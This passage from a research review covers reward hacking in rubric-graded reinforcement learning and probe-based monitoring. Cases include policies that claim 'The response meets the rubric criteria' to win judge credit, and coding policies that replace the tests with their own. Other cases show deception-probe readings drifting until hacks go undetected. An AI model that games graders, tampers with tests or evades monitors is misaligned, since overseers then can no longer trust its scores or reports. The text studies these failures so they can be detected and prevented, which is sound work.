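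The most common specific mistake, at 32.9%, was to credit an answer that met only one of two joint requirements. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the share of each type of mistake hardly differed between judges or subjects, or during training. This fits the definition of exploitation, since the policy produced more of the errors that the judges already made. However, the categories are broad, so a new way of fooling the judges could fall into an existing category.

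*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) directly tested whether a judge's verdict depends on the content it describes. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers from training, deleting everything that satisfied a particular criterion and leaving the generic statements. Two judges then graded the edited answers. GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of the credits it had given before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and kept the required content, the judges still gave 93.1% and 95.0% of their original credits. The required content therefore made some difference, but the judges still gave most of the credits without it.

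A policy can sometimes earn a high score just by claiming that its answer is good. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a policy on answers written by a teacher model that could see the rubric, then trained it on science rubrics. When asked for a physics derivation, the policy described a derivation, claimed a length of at least 7,000 words, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers for this kind of language. When the same judge regraded those answers under instructions to give no credit for such claims alone, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

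Regrading lowered a second policy's score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Before the same reinforcement learning, this policy had learned from the teacher's word-by-word predictions on its own answers. What a policy learns before reinforcement learning can therefore affect which errors it later exploits.

One remedy is to make judges point to evidence. For their final comparisons, Wang, Shi and colleagues required the judge to quote supporting text and checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses programs instead of a judge where a criterion allows it, and otherwise shows the judge only the material it needs. Fan and Yoon ask for three scores per criterion and use the lowest:

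credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

The judge scores each answer on satisfaction (the usual verdict), coverage (whether the required content is present), and support (whether evidence backs it up). An answer that scores 1 for satisfaction but 0 for coverage gets no reward. Removing the coverage and support checks, along with a related limit on unsupported claims, lowered results on two medical benchmarks by 1.22 and 2.59 points in single runs. But the same judge gives all three scores, so if it hallucinates the required content, it may get coverage wrong too.

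### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and compute how likely the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [log p(answer given prompt) − log p(answer given prompt and rubric)]

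The log-probabilities are averages per token. If an answer's tokens average −0.6 with the rubric and −1.0 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it.

This is a useful target because the policy does much better when it has the criteria. In the medical run with the weak judge, its reference scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training when it answered with the rubric, and never rose above 0.38 without it.

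Within each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the reference score was 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judges' scores peaked only at or near the end of training, so they gave no sign that training should stop earlier. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the gap was the better guide to when to stop, but the difference in reference score was small. Stopping at the gap's peak would have given a reference score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the training score's peak.

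The gap can't show which verdicts are false. It also measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, including its omissions. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though the answers had become worse in ways the rubric hardly measured.

### True verdicts, worse answers

To look for such a decline, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the final policy from that run with the original model. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

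| | Completeness | Factual correctness | Conciseness | Relevance | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.56 | 4.85 | 5.71 | 5.91 | 5.76 | 4.91 |
| Trained policy | 5.63 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 4.82 | 5.61 | 3.89 |

The trained policy improved only on completeness. Overall quality declined even with the better judge, though less than it did with the weak judge.

The instructions for the rubric-free comparison may have widened the difference. Judges were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favors the original model's style. The conflict was also weaker on HealthBench, where the rubric-free judges preferred the original model in about 57% of the comparisons with a clear winner.

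A likely cause is what the training rubrics reward. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about correctness or about avoiding something carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could be wrong. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share for correctness and avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational, because they didn't train on rubrics with a different balance.

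*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies the weighted sum as another cause. After a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria agreed by physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

The researchers tested the reward's incentives before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore omit the crucial advice and still gain reward overall by mentioning a medical term, even if every verdict on it was true.

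Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if everything in it holds. If the criteria are independent, the value of satisfying one of them becomes

value = group's share of the weight · probability that all the other criteria in the group hold

If two criteria in a group are each met 90% of the time, meeting the third is worth 81% of the group's share. If they are each met 20% of the time, it is worth only 4%, so the policy no longer gains much by collecting easy points. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The full method also removes a group's credit for specified failures, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the detailed ones, better than ordinary rubric training on both. The untrained model scored much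 higher on the physicians' criteria, at 54.1.

Grouping requirements makes the explanation less detailed, because the judge returns one verdict per group and a reader can't see which requirement failed. Grouping also relies on judges to check several requirements together, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges' most common error was counting a compound criterion as met when only part of it was.

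### Rubric dropout

A shortcut that satisfies a fixed criterion earns the same points at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such shortcuts earn points less reliably. They first measured the problem by training Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the models' answers to separate benchmarks.

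For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics, the proxy and reference scores rose together at first, but the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In science, the reference score dropped about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Gao and colleagues found the same overoptimization with ordinary reward models, and using a readable list of criteria did not prevent it here.

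Rubric dropout removes a random fraction f of the criteria from the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. All answers to a prompt in a given step are scored on the same remaining criteria, since GRPO compares them with one another. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

Dropout affects answers differently depending on where their points come from. Let dₖ be an answer's verdict on criterion k minus the group's average verdict. If each criterion is dropped independently, the answer's lead over its group, before GRPO rescales it, has

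average = (1 − f) · Σ wₖdₖ

variance = f(1 − f) · Σ wₖ²dₖ²

Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. An answer that depends on one trick therefore gets a less reliable reward than one that is better in several ways. The average shrinks equally for both, so dropout doesn't remove the incentive to use the trick. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

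The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600, in percent. False credits are criteria that the training judge accepted but the reference judge rejected, as a share of all criteria.

| Model | Reference score: no dropout | 30% | 50% | False credits: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 40.4 | 38.9 | 37.2 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
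| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 57.6 | 53.2 | 55.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 37.3 | 29.8 | 29.5 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 46.7 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 48.3 | 45.4 | 44.1 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline, and peak scores were similar with and without it. For the 8-billion-parameter science model, the reference score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

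Even with dropout, many rubric verdicts would have misled a developer who read them. At step 600, the training judge gave the 8-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout credit for 87.1% of the criteria. The reference judge rejected many of these credits, equal to 37.9% of all criteria, so about 44% of the credits were false, down from 47% without dropout. In science, the share fell from 48% to 39%.

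Duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because a shortcut keeps earning points if any copy remains. If each criterion is dropped independently with 50% probability, three copies of a requirement all disappear only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so all three copies disappear 50% of the time. Compared with ordinary dropout, it raised the reference score by 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of subject and model size, and reduced false credits by 1.3 to 3.4 points.

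Those gains are uncertain because nearly every result comes from one run. For the 4-billion-parameter medical model, Yang and colleagues ran both methods twice. Ordinary dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1, and block dropout scored 25.1 and 25.9. The two ordinary runs differ by 3.1 points, which is more than any reported gain from block dropout. The reported 2.8-point gain uses only the later run of each method. The 7-point gain from ordinary dropout in science is harder to attribute to chance.

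### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, researchers don't know in advance which of a judge's errors the policy will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL in which they do. It adds a bonus for one chosen feature to the judge's usual score:

training score = usual score + 0.5 · (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

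The four features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a specific format. The researchers planted each one in two training sets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct, and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on each of the eight combinations. They marked the start of hacking as the step by which two measures had both passed set thresholds: the gap between the two scores, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature.

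The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The researchers suspect that it wrote the feature too rarely in the other two, which agrees with the earlier point that training cannot reinforce what a policy never produces. They explain the timing in the other runs by how often the feature appeared in good answers early in training:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers / odds of the feature in other answers

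A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful answers.

| Planted preference | Training set | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) | Detection agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Specific format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
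| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

Within each training set, a higher ratio went with an earlier start. This matches the toy example in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, where traits that accompanied good actions spread with them. There were only six runs, but the pattern suggests that a late start doesn't mean a rubric is safe. Self-praise took over 450 steps to appear, but it then did the most damage on HealthBench, where the policy scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without a planted bias.

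The last column shows an AI agent's estimates of when hacking began, based on a search of the training logs. The agent had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compared early and late answers, guessed the shortcut, and narrowed down when the shortcut first appeared. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, and most of the error came from the format run, where hacking began gradually. General coding agents were less accurate, and two monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

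Developers could use a detector like this to decide when to recheck a rubric. But real judges are harder to audit because they have many overlapping biases, whereas CHERRL planted one at a time. The comparison also covers only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

### Can revised rubrics stay ahead of the policy?

Developers can also change the rubric when they find a problem. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained a model to write research reports, used rubrics that evolve during training because static ones do not adapt as the policy explores. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, the project adds negative rules as new forms of hacking appear.

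*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) revises rubrics at every step by comparing the policy's highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If a judge model labels the policy's answer as exploiting a criterion, it rewrites the criterion or adds a rule that sets the whole score to zero if an answer breaks it. Otherwise, it turns the most important difference in quality between the two answers into a sharper criterion.

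In one example, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only that the output be a script. The policy wrote Python code and received credit. The revised rubric required a broadcast script and excluded programming scripts. In another example, a rubric required detailed examples and studies about music and plant growth, which the policy could satisfy with general discussion. The revision required at least two named studies or experiments.

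With fixed rubrics, the policy's win rate against the reference answers peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding two general rules against hacking delayed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300, on average over three runs, and was still rising. It also rose against a model not used in training, so the policy had not simply learned to beat GPT-4.1's answers.

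The reference answers were important for finding the exploits. Two leading models agreed with 95.2% of CARE's decisions about hacking when it had a reference answer and 65.3% when it did not. A method that instead compared the current policy's answers with those of an earlier policy gave mixed results and did worse than fixed rubrics on one benchmark. CARE therefore needs a good answer to each prompt in advance, which may not be possible for tasks that nobody can yet do well.

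Repairs made during training also come late, because, as *RubricArmor* (2026) argues, they respond only to behavior the policy has already produced. In CARE, a revision takes effect when its prompt next comes up, about 94 steps later. In the CHERRL runs, most shortcuts spread rapidly within 100 steps of their start. CARE's sharper criteria may still close some loopholes before the policy finds them. *RubricArmor* instead simulates hacking before training and repairs the rubric against it, which helps only if the simulated hacking resembles what the policy later does.

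A rubric repaired during one training run may also not suit another. Fan and Yoon revise criteria between stages of training, and accept a change only if it keeps the original meaning and brings the judge closer to a reference panel on separate answers. They also give more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often. On the difficult part of HealthBench, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 8.83 before training and 13.02 with the full method. When they restarted training and used the final rubric throughout, the model scored only 9.04, less than the 10.56 it reached with ordinary GRPO and a fixed judge. These are single runs, but they suggest that the revisions helped by matching the policy's errors at each stage, rather than by producing a generally better rubric.

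Revised criteria are easier to recheck than the features of a retrained reward model because people can compare the old and new wording, but there can be a lot to read. Fan and Yoon's method revised 4,727 of the 10,448 HealthBench criteria while training one model and relied on other models to check the changes. Like Li and colleagues, they judge success mainly by benchmark scores and win rates. These can show that answers improved, but not how many verdicts under the revised rubrics were correct.

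## Do probes stay accurate when their readings shape the reward?

A probe computes its verdict from activations with a few multiplications, while a judge model has to generate its verdict as text, so probes use little enough compute to score every answer in a training run. But if a probe reads the policy's own activations, each update to the policy can change the probe's readings as well as the answers. Activations shift somewhat in any training run, so it helps to know first how far they shift when no probe is involved.

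### How far do features move in ordinary training?

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* measured this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on math problems for 600 GRPO steps. Only correct answers in a required format earned the reward. The study applied a fixed sparse autoencoder to the activations at the last token of each prompt. Every checkpoint processed the same text up to that token, so any change in the activations had to come from the weights.

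A feature's drift is its average activation at the end of training minus its average at the start. The largest drift was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27 of 28. These values are doubtful because another table in the paper lists drifts of up to 0.81 for individual features. The increase with depth is probably more reliable.

The features that grew the most responded to arithmetic operators, math delimiters and breaks between steps, while those that shrank the most responded to the objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the growth came in the first 50 training steps. Adding the directions of the growing features to the original model's activations raised the share of answers that earned the reward from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after actual training. Most of this gain came from putting answers in the required format.

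So the features that moved were mostly the ones that helped earn the reward. The readings of a probe for an unrelated concept might barely change in such a run, though the study didn't test any probes. Penalizing a policy for high probe readings is different, because the probe's concept then affects the reward.

### Rewarding a policy with probes on a frozen copy

Developers can avoid drift by running the probe on a frozen copy of the starting model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, used this method to train Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to correct its own factual errors.

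Prasad and colleagues first used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, to pick out the factual claims in Gemma's long answers and label each one as supported or hallucinated. They then trained probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce these labels. One probe finds where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is hallucinated. If that probability is high, the policy receives the claim in a separate context and writes a short intervention that maintains, retracts or corrects it.

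Two further probes supply the reward, one for retractions and one for corrections. Each estimates the probability that an intervention really resolves the error, again after training on Gemini's judgments. The full reward is a product:

reward = readability · relevance · probe's estimate of success

The original Gemma rates readability and relevance as an ordinary text judge. The reward is the product of these two ratings and the probe estimate, so an intervention with ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 and a probe estimate of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.36. Garbled text therefore gets a low reward even if its probe estimate is high.

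During training, the reward probes read only the original model's activations, so the policy can exploit them only by writing text that they misjudge.

After 360 steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This figure includes a search at the time of use, in which the policy writes 32 interventions and the reward probes help to choose one. Prasad and colleagues split the reduction into three parts:

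| Source of the reduction | Share of original hallucinations removed |
|---|---|
| The policy writes fewer hallucinations without help | 10% |
| Inserting interventions into an answer makes the rest of it more accurate | 35% |
| Interventions resolve hallucinations already written | 13% |

Much of this reduction doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring probes and its own interventions inserted. The 10% figure is the clearest measure of what the policy learned to do unaided.

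Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading the first 300 steps with Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800, or about 90 times less per graded intervention. When each method chose among 256 interventions by the untrained model, the probes' choices also succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those based on Gemma's own written judgments. Gemma's activations thus contained information about quality that its written ratings did not express well.

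There was little sign of overoptimization. By Gemini's assessment, successful interventions became more common for most of the run, and the rate of successful corrections was still rising at the end. The policy's answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 before, so it had not simply stopped making claims. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini rated the policy's answers better 50.9% of the time. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so it would tend to miss any error that the probes had learned from it. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

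Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained policy's activations. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 interventions, once with the original model's activations and once with the policy's, and the success rates were essentially the same. The test used only one seed. It shows that the probes still ranked interventions well, but not that a reading of 0.7 still meant a 70% chance of success. Training also hadn't rewarded the policy for changing those activations. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that a policy might learn to fool even the frozen probes if optimized further.

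### Probes that grade rubric criteria

A probe on a frozen model can also replace the judge in rubric-based training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model a question, an answer and one criterion, then trained a linear probe on the model's last-token activation to predict whether GPT-4o would mark the criterion as met. They combined these probabilities into a score using the rubric's weights. A developer can still see which criteria earned points, but gets no written justification for any of them.

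They used such probes to train a separate 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions, and GPT-4o graded the finished policies. The untrained policy scored 0.232. Accuracy in the table is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria, measured on a fixed set of answers.

| Evaluator | Accuracy on fixed answers | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on 0.6B model | 0.793 | 0.562 |
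| Probe on 1.7B model | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe on 4B model | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe on 8B model | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model writing its verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Accuracy on stored answers was a poor way to choose an evaluator here, since the most accurate probe trained the worst policy and the least accurate evaluator trained the second best. Xie and colleagues suspect that the larger probes gave too many answers nearly the same high score, which left GRPO with few real differences to learn from. The accuracies are only a rough guide to the probes used in training, because the researchers fitted those probes separately on 500 answers.

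The 8B judge also needed 10.7 times as much computing time as the probe on the 1.7B model. GPT-4o supplied both the probe's labels and the final scores, so errors that the probe had copied from GPT-4o could go undetected in the scores. As a partial check, members of the research team compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which policy wrote which, and preferred the trained policy's answer in 72.

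Even a frozen probe's accuracy depends on which model wrote the text. When Xie and colleagues added answers from two other model families to the test set, the 1.7B probe's accuracy fell from 0.835 to 0.741, although nobody had optimized those answers against the probe. A policy's writing also changes during training, so some loss of accuracy is likely even if the policy never learns to exploit the probe.

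### When the probe reads the policy itself

A frozen copy takes extra memory and must process every answer again. Reading the activations that the policy already produces takes less memory and computation, and Wong and colleagues tested this approach. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on three tasks, each with a loophole, and ran every experiment with ten seeds. The model wrote no reasoning before its answers, so the results don't show how such training affects written reasoning.

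| Task | Intended behavior | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | Write code that passes the tests | The policy can replace the tests with its own |
| Medical questions | Agree with a physician's answer | Agreeing with a patient's wrong guess earns half credit |
| Short biographies | Be accurate, detailed and well written | Detail counts double, so invented facts pay |

Most of the experiments used the programming task, where code earned 0.5 points for running and another 3 for passing the tests. The researchers trained a probe on unrelated examples of deception and subtracted 3 points from any answer it flagged. On stored programming answers, the probe caught 51% of the hacks and wrongly flagged about 10% of the other answers.

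Most runs still learned to hack. Running the same answers through the original model showed that the policy first began to write hacks that the probe would have missed even on the original activations. Representation drift appeared only after hacking had become common. Someone who examined only the finished policy would find both undetectable hacks and drift, and might wrongly conclude that drift started the hacking.

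The average drift was −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hack that scored 0.60 on the original activations would score 0.36 after a drift of that size, below the probe's cutoff of 0.48. The drift was strongest in layer 22, which the probe read. Probes for the same concept drifted less in layer 18, not at all in layer 9, and slightly upward in layers 27 and 35. Probes on several layers could therefore help reveal drift, at least if the reward depends on only one of them.

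A more specialized probe, trained on hacks from three earlier runs without a monitor, worked better. When the researchers repeated those runs with the same seeds and a penalty, none of them hacked, and the average drift was zero. With seven new seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems, the probe still suppressed hacking. But its readings drifted by −0.32, so a low hacking rate didn't mean the probe was still accurate.

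### Why random errors do less harm

Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by reversing a random share of the true labels. Monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking as well as, or better than, real probes and judges of equal or greater accuracy. Because these errors are random, like a judge's chance errors, they contain no pattern for the policy to learn.

With such a monitor, the average reward depends only on its accuracy a and on the share s of problems that the policy can solve honestly:

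reward for hacking = 3.5 − 3a

reward for an honest attempt = 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

When the policy started hacking, it could solve a share s of about 35% of the problems. With a 90% accurate monitor, hacking then earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt earns 1.25. The two rewards are equal when the monitor's accuracy is 1 − s/2, or 82.5% here. By this calculation, hacking should still earn more than an honest attempt under a 70% accurate monitor, yet that monitor did no worse than the realistic ones, whose errors the policy could learn.

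Easier problems should also help, according to the formula. If the policy can solve 49% of them, the break-even accuracy falls to 75.5%. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor, from 100% of runs to 60%. This is probably because GRPO compares answers within a group, so a hack has an advantage over honest answers that fail but not over those that pass.

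Accuracy on stored answers was also a poor guide to how well judge models worked in training. Four judges had accuracies of 85% to 92% before training. One of them, GLM 5.1, was no more accurate than Qwen3 235B, but policies trained with it solved 19.4% of new problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. The more capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

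A second judge wasn't much protection either. In three runs that trained a policy against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues then gave the same answers to three judges that weren't used in training, and their accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. The policy had found weaknesses the judges shared, perhaps because none of them was strong enough or because all four used the same prompt. Experiments that use a judge model as their reference score therefore can't assume its errors are independent just because it was kept out of training.

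### Penalizing flagged answers or leaving them out

Instead of penalizing a flagged answer, developers can screen it out, which means that it has no effect on the policy's score-based update. Consider a group with two honest failures, one hack that the probe flags and one that it misses:

| Answer | Score with penalty | Advantage | Score with screening | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | 0.5 | −0.58 | 0.5 | −0.71 |
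| Honest failure | 0.5 | −0.58 | 0.5 | −0.71 |
| Flagged hack | 0.5 | −0.58 | left out | none |
| Missed hack | 3.5 | 1.73 | 3.5 | 1.41 |

Both methods reinforce the hack that the probe misses. The penalty also makes the flagged hack less likely, which gives the policy direct information about what the probe detects. Screening withholds most of that information.

Screening with a probe eliminated representation drift in the programming runs, but policies still learned to hack by exploiting the probe's existing errors. Screening with a judge did not help. Even when perfect labels were used to screen out every true hack, policies hacked in 4 of 10 runs. The definition of a hack excluded failed attempts and answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem. Those answers stayed in training, so replacing the tests could still become more common.

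Strengthening the penalty involves a trade-off. Wong and colleagues divided the average penalty early in training by the rest of the reward. When this ratio was higher, the policy hacked the reward in fewer runs (a correlation of −0.65), but the probe's readings drifted further downward (−0.24). The strongest setting subtracted up to 6 points from the reward in proportion to the probe's reading. In 40% of those runs, the policy collapsed into worthless answers that the probe didn't flag, because avoiding the penalty had come to matter more than solving the problem.

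One run shows why developers should measure drift even when the answers look fine. Its probe had a low cutoff and initially flagged about 60% of answers. The policy never learned to hack, so every flag was a false alarm. By step 400 the average drift was −0.2, and the probe had become more accurate on the policy's current answers because it flagged almost none of them. But the share of stored real hacks it caught had fallen from 89% to 48%, so the probe had eroded even though the policy never exploited it. A developer who watched only the answers and the flags would have seen steady improvement.

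### Do the lessons carry over to other tasks?

Based on the programming runs, Wong and colleagues recommended lowering the monitor's cutoff to catch more hacks, training on easier problems, using a more capable judge, and screening with probes instead of penalizing. They then tried these changes on the other two tasks.

On the medical questions, the first version of the probe didn't reduce hacking. The improved version cut it by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, and medical accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. An improved judge did about as well. On stored answers, the probe caught 75% of the hacks at its new cutoff but also flagged 48% of the other answers. Screening can still work with so many false alarms because discarding an answer reduces the training data but doesn't teach the policy that the answer was bad.

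Biographies were harder for the probe. It caught 68% of hallucinated biographies in stored examples but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking spread during training. The improvements reduced hacking by 9 points with the probe and by 86.2 points with the judge, eliminating it in the judge's case. Easier prompts and screening, both useful elsewhere, slightly hurt the probe here. No method removed hacking on any of the tasks without reducing performance somewhat.

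These experiments cover one small model and loopholes that the researchers understood in advance, and they measure drift only on the programming task. Larger models may find subtler hacks, and few developers will have true labels to check a monitor against.

### Does the probe cause the drift?

Preliminary runs on the programming task, from December 2025, had looked much better for probes. The policy didn't hack in any run with a probe penalty, and the probe did better than a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy. But there were only three seeds and 200 steps, half as many as in the later study. The probe had also learned from examples of the same kinds of loophole, not from unrelated deception. The later experiments with a specialized probe also suppressed hacking, but they measured drift separately and found it on new seeds.

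A researcher from a related project on deception probes has since questioned whether the policies were learning to fool the probe. On this account, training on hacked answers changes how the model represents hacking, so that it no longer registers as deceptive. The researcher supported this by measuring drift on fixed examples of hacks and by giving each model a 20-question quiz on whether overriding an evaluation is acceptable:

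| Model | Drift in layer 22 | Quiz answers endorsing it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 6 |
| After reinforcement learning without a probe | −0.17 | 10 |
| After reinforcement learning with a probe penalty | −0.25 | 14 |
| After fine-tuning on hacks from the penalty runs | −0.27 | 12 |
| After fine-tuning on hacks written by the original model when prompted | −0.13 | 10 |

About two thirds of the drift appeared without any probe in the reward. Imitating the hacks from the penalty runs reproduced all of the drift. But those hacks had survived selection by the probe, so the probe still influenced that result indirectly. The last row avoids this problem and shows about half the effect. The account could also explain why the drift was strongest in the layer the probe read, since the researchers had chosen that layer because it carried the clearest signal.

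Two of Wong and colleagues' results are hard to explain this way. In the run with a low cutoff, the readings drifted even though the policy never hacked, so there were no hacked answers to learn from. With screening, policies hacked, but the readings didn't drift. It therefore seems likely that training on hacks causes much of the drift in runs that hack, and that a penalty can also cause drift by itself. The reanalysis is a small follow-up and doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

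The cause affects what a reading means. If the model no longer represents hacking as deceptive, a low score from a deception probe may correctly reflect the model's internal state, but it is useless for finding hacks. The resulting explanation would be true in one sense if the developer labeled the probe "deception," but false if the label was "reward hacking." The remedy also depends on the cause, since keeping hacks out of the training data addresses changed representations, while a frozen copy or screening addresses pressure from the penalty.

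### Preference training, fine-tuning and retrained probes

Developers can also use probes outside reinforcement learning. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two methods on a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters. For direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, they sampled five answers to each prompt. The answer with the lowest toxicity reading became the preferred one, and the answer with the highest became the rejected one. For supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments, they added the probe's reading to the loss:

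loss = language modeling loss + λ · probe's toxicity estimate

The original model gave toxic answers to about 22% of test prompts. The table shows the results after training. AUC measures how well a probe separates toxic from harmless answers. Held-out probes were fitted before training but not used in it, while retrained probes were fitted afterward to the new activations.

| Training | Toxic answers | AUC of probes used in training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of retrained probes |
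|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Probes remained usable under both methods. Fine-tuning against one probe reduced its AUC only from 0.974 to 0.942, even though gradients flowed through the probe into the model's weights. But the fine-tuning did little to limit toxicity, which still rose well above its original level. A stronger penalty might have lowered both toxicity and the probe's accuracy.

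Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO preserves the probe's signal because the model has to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. A simpler explanation is that training did not reward drift. Wehner and Fritz scored all the answers once, using the original model's activations, before DPO began, so later changes to the activations could not alter any preference. The experiment therefore resembles training with a frozen copy.

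The comparison with the text classifier is also uncertain. After training with the classifier, newly fitted probes did worse than old ones (0.770 against 0.866). Refitting shouldn't normally hurt, so the new probes may have scored low because few toxic answers remained to learn from. All the results come from one seed, and with 100 test prompts, the difference between 11% and 15% is only four answers.

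AUC can also hide a change that matters in use. Suppose toxic answers scored 0.8 and harmless ones 0.4 before training, but 0.3 and 0.1 afterward. The probe still ranks toxic answers above harmless ones, so its AUC is unchanged, but a cutoff of 0.5 now misses every toxic answer. Wehner and Fritz believe something like this happened in their fine-tuning runs, and that a lower cutoff would restore much of the accuracy. However, the scores are no longer accurate if read as probabilities.

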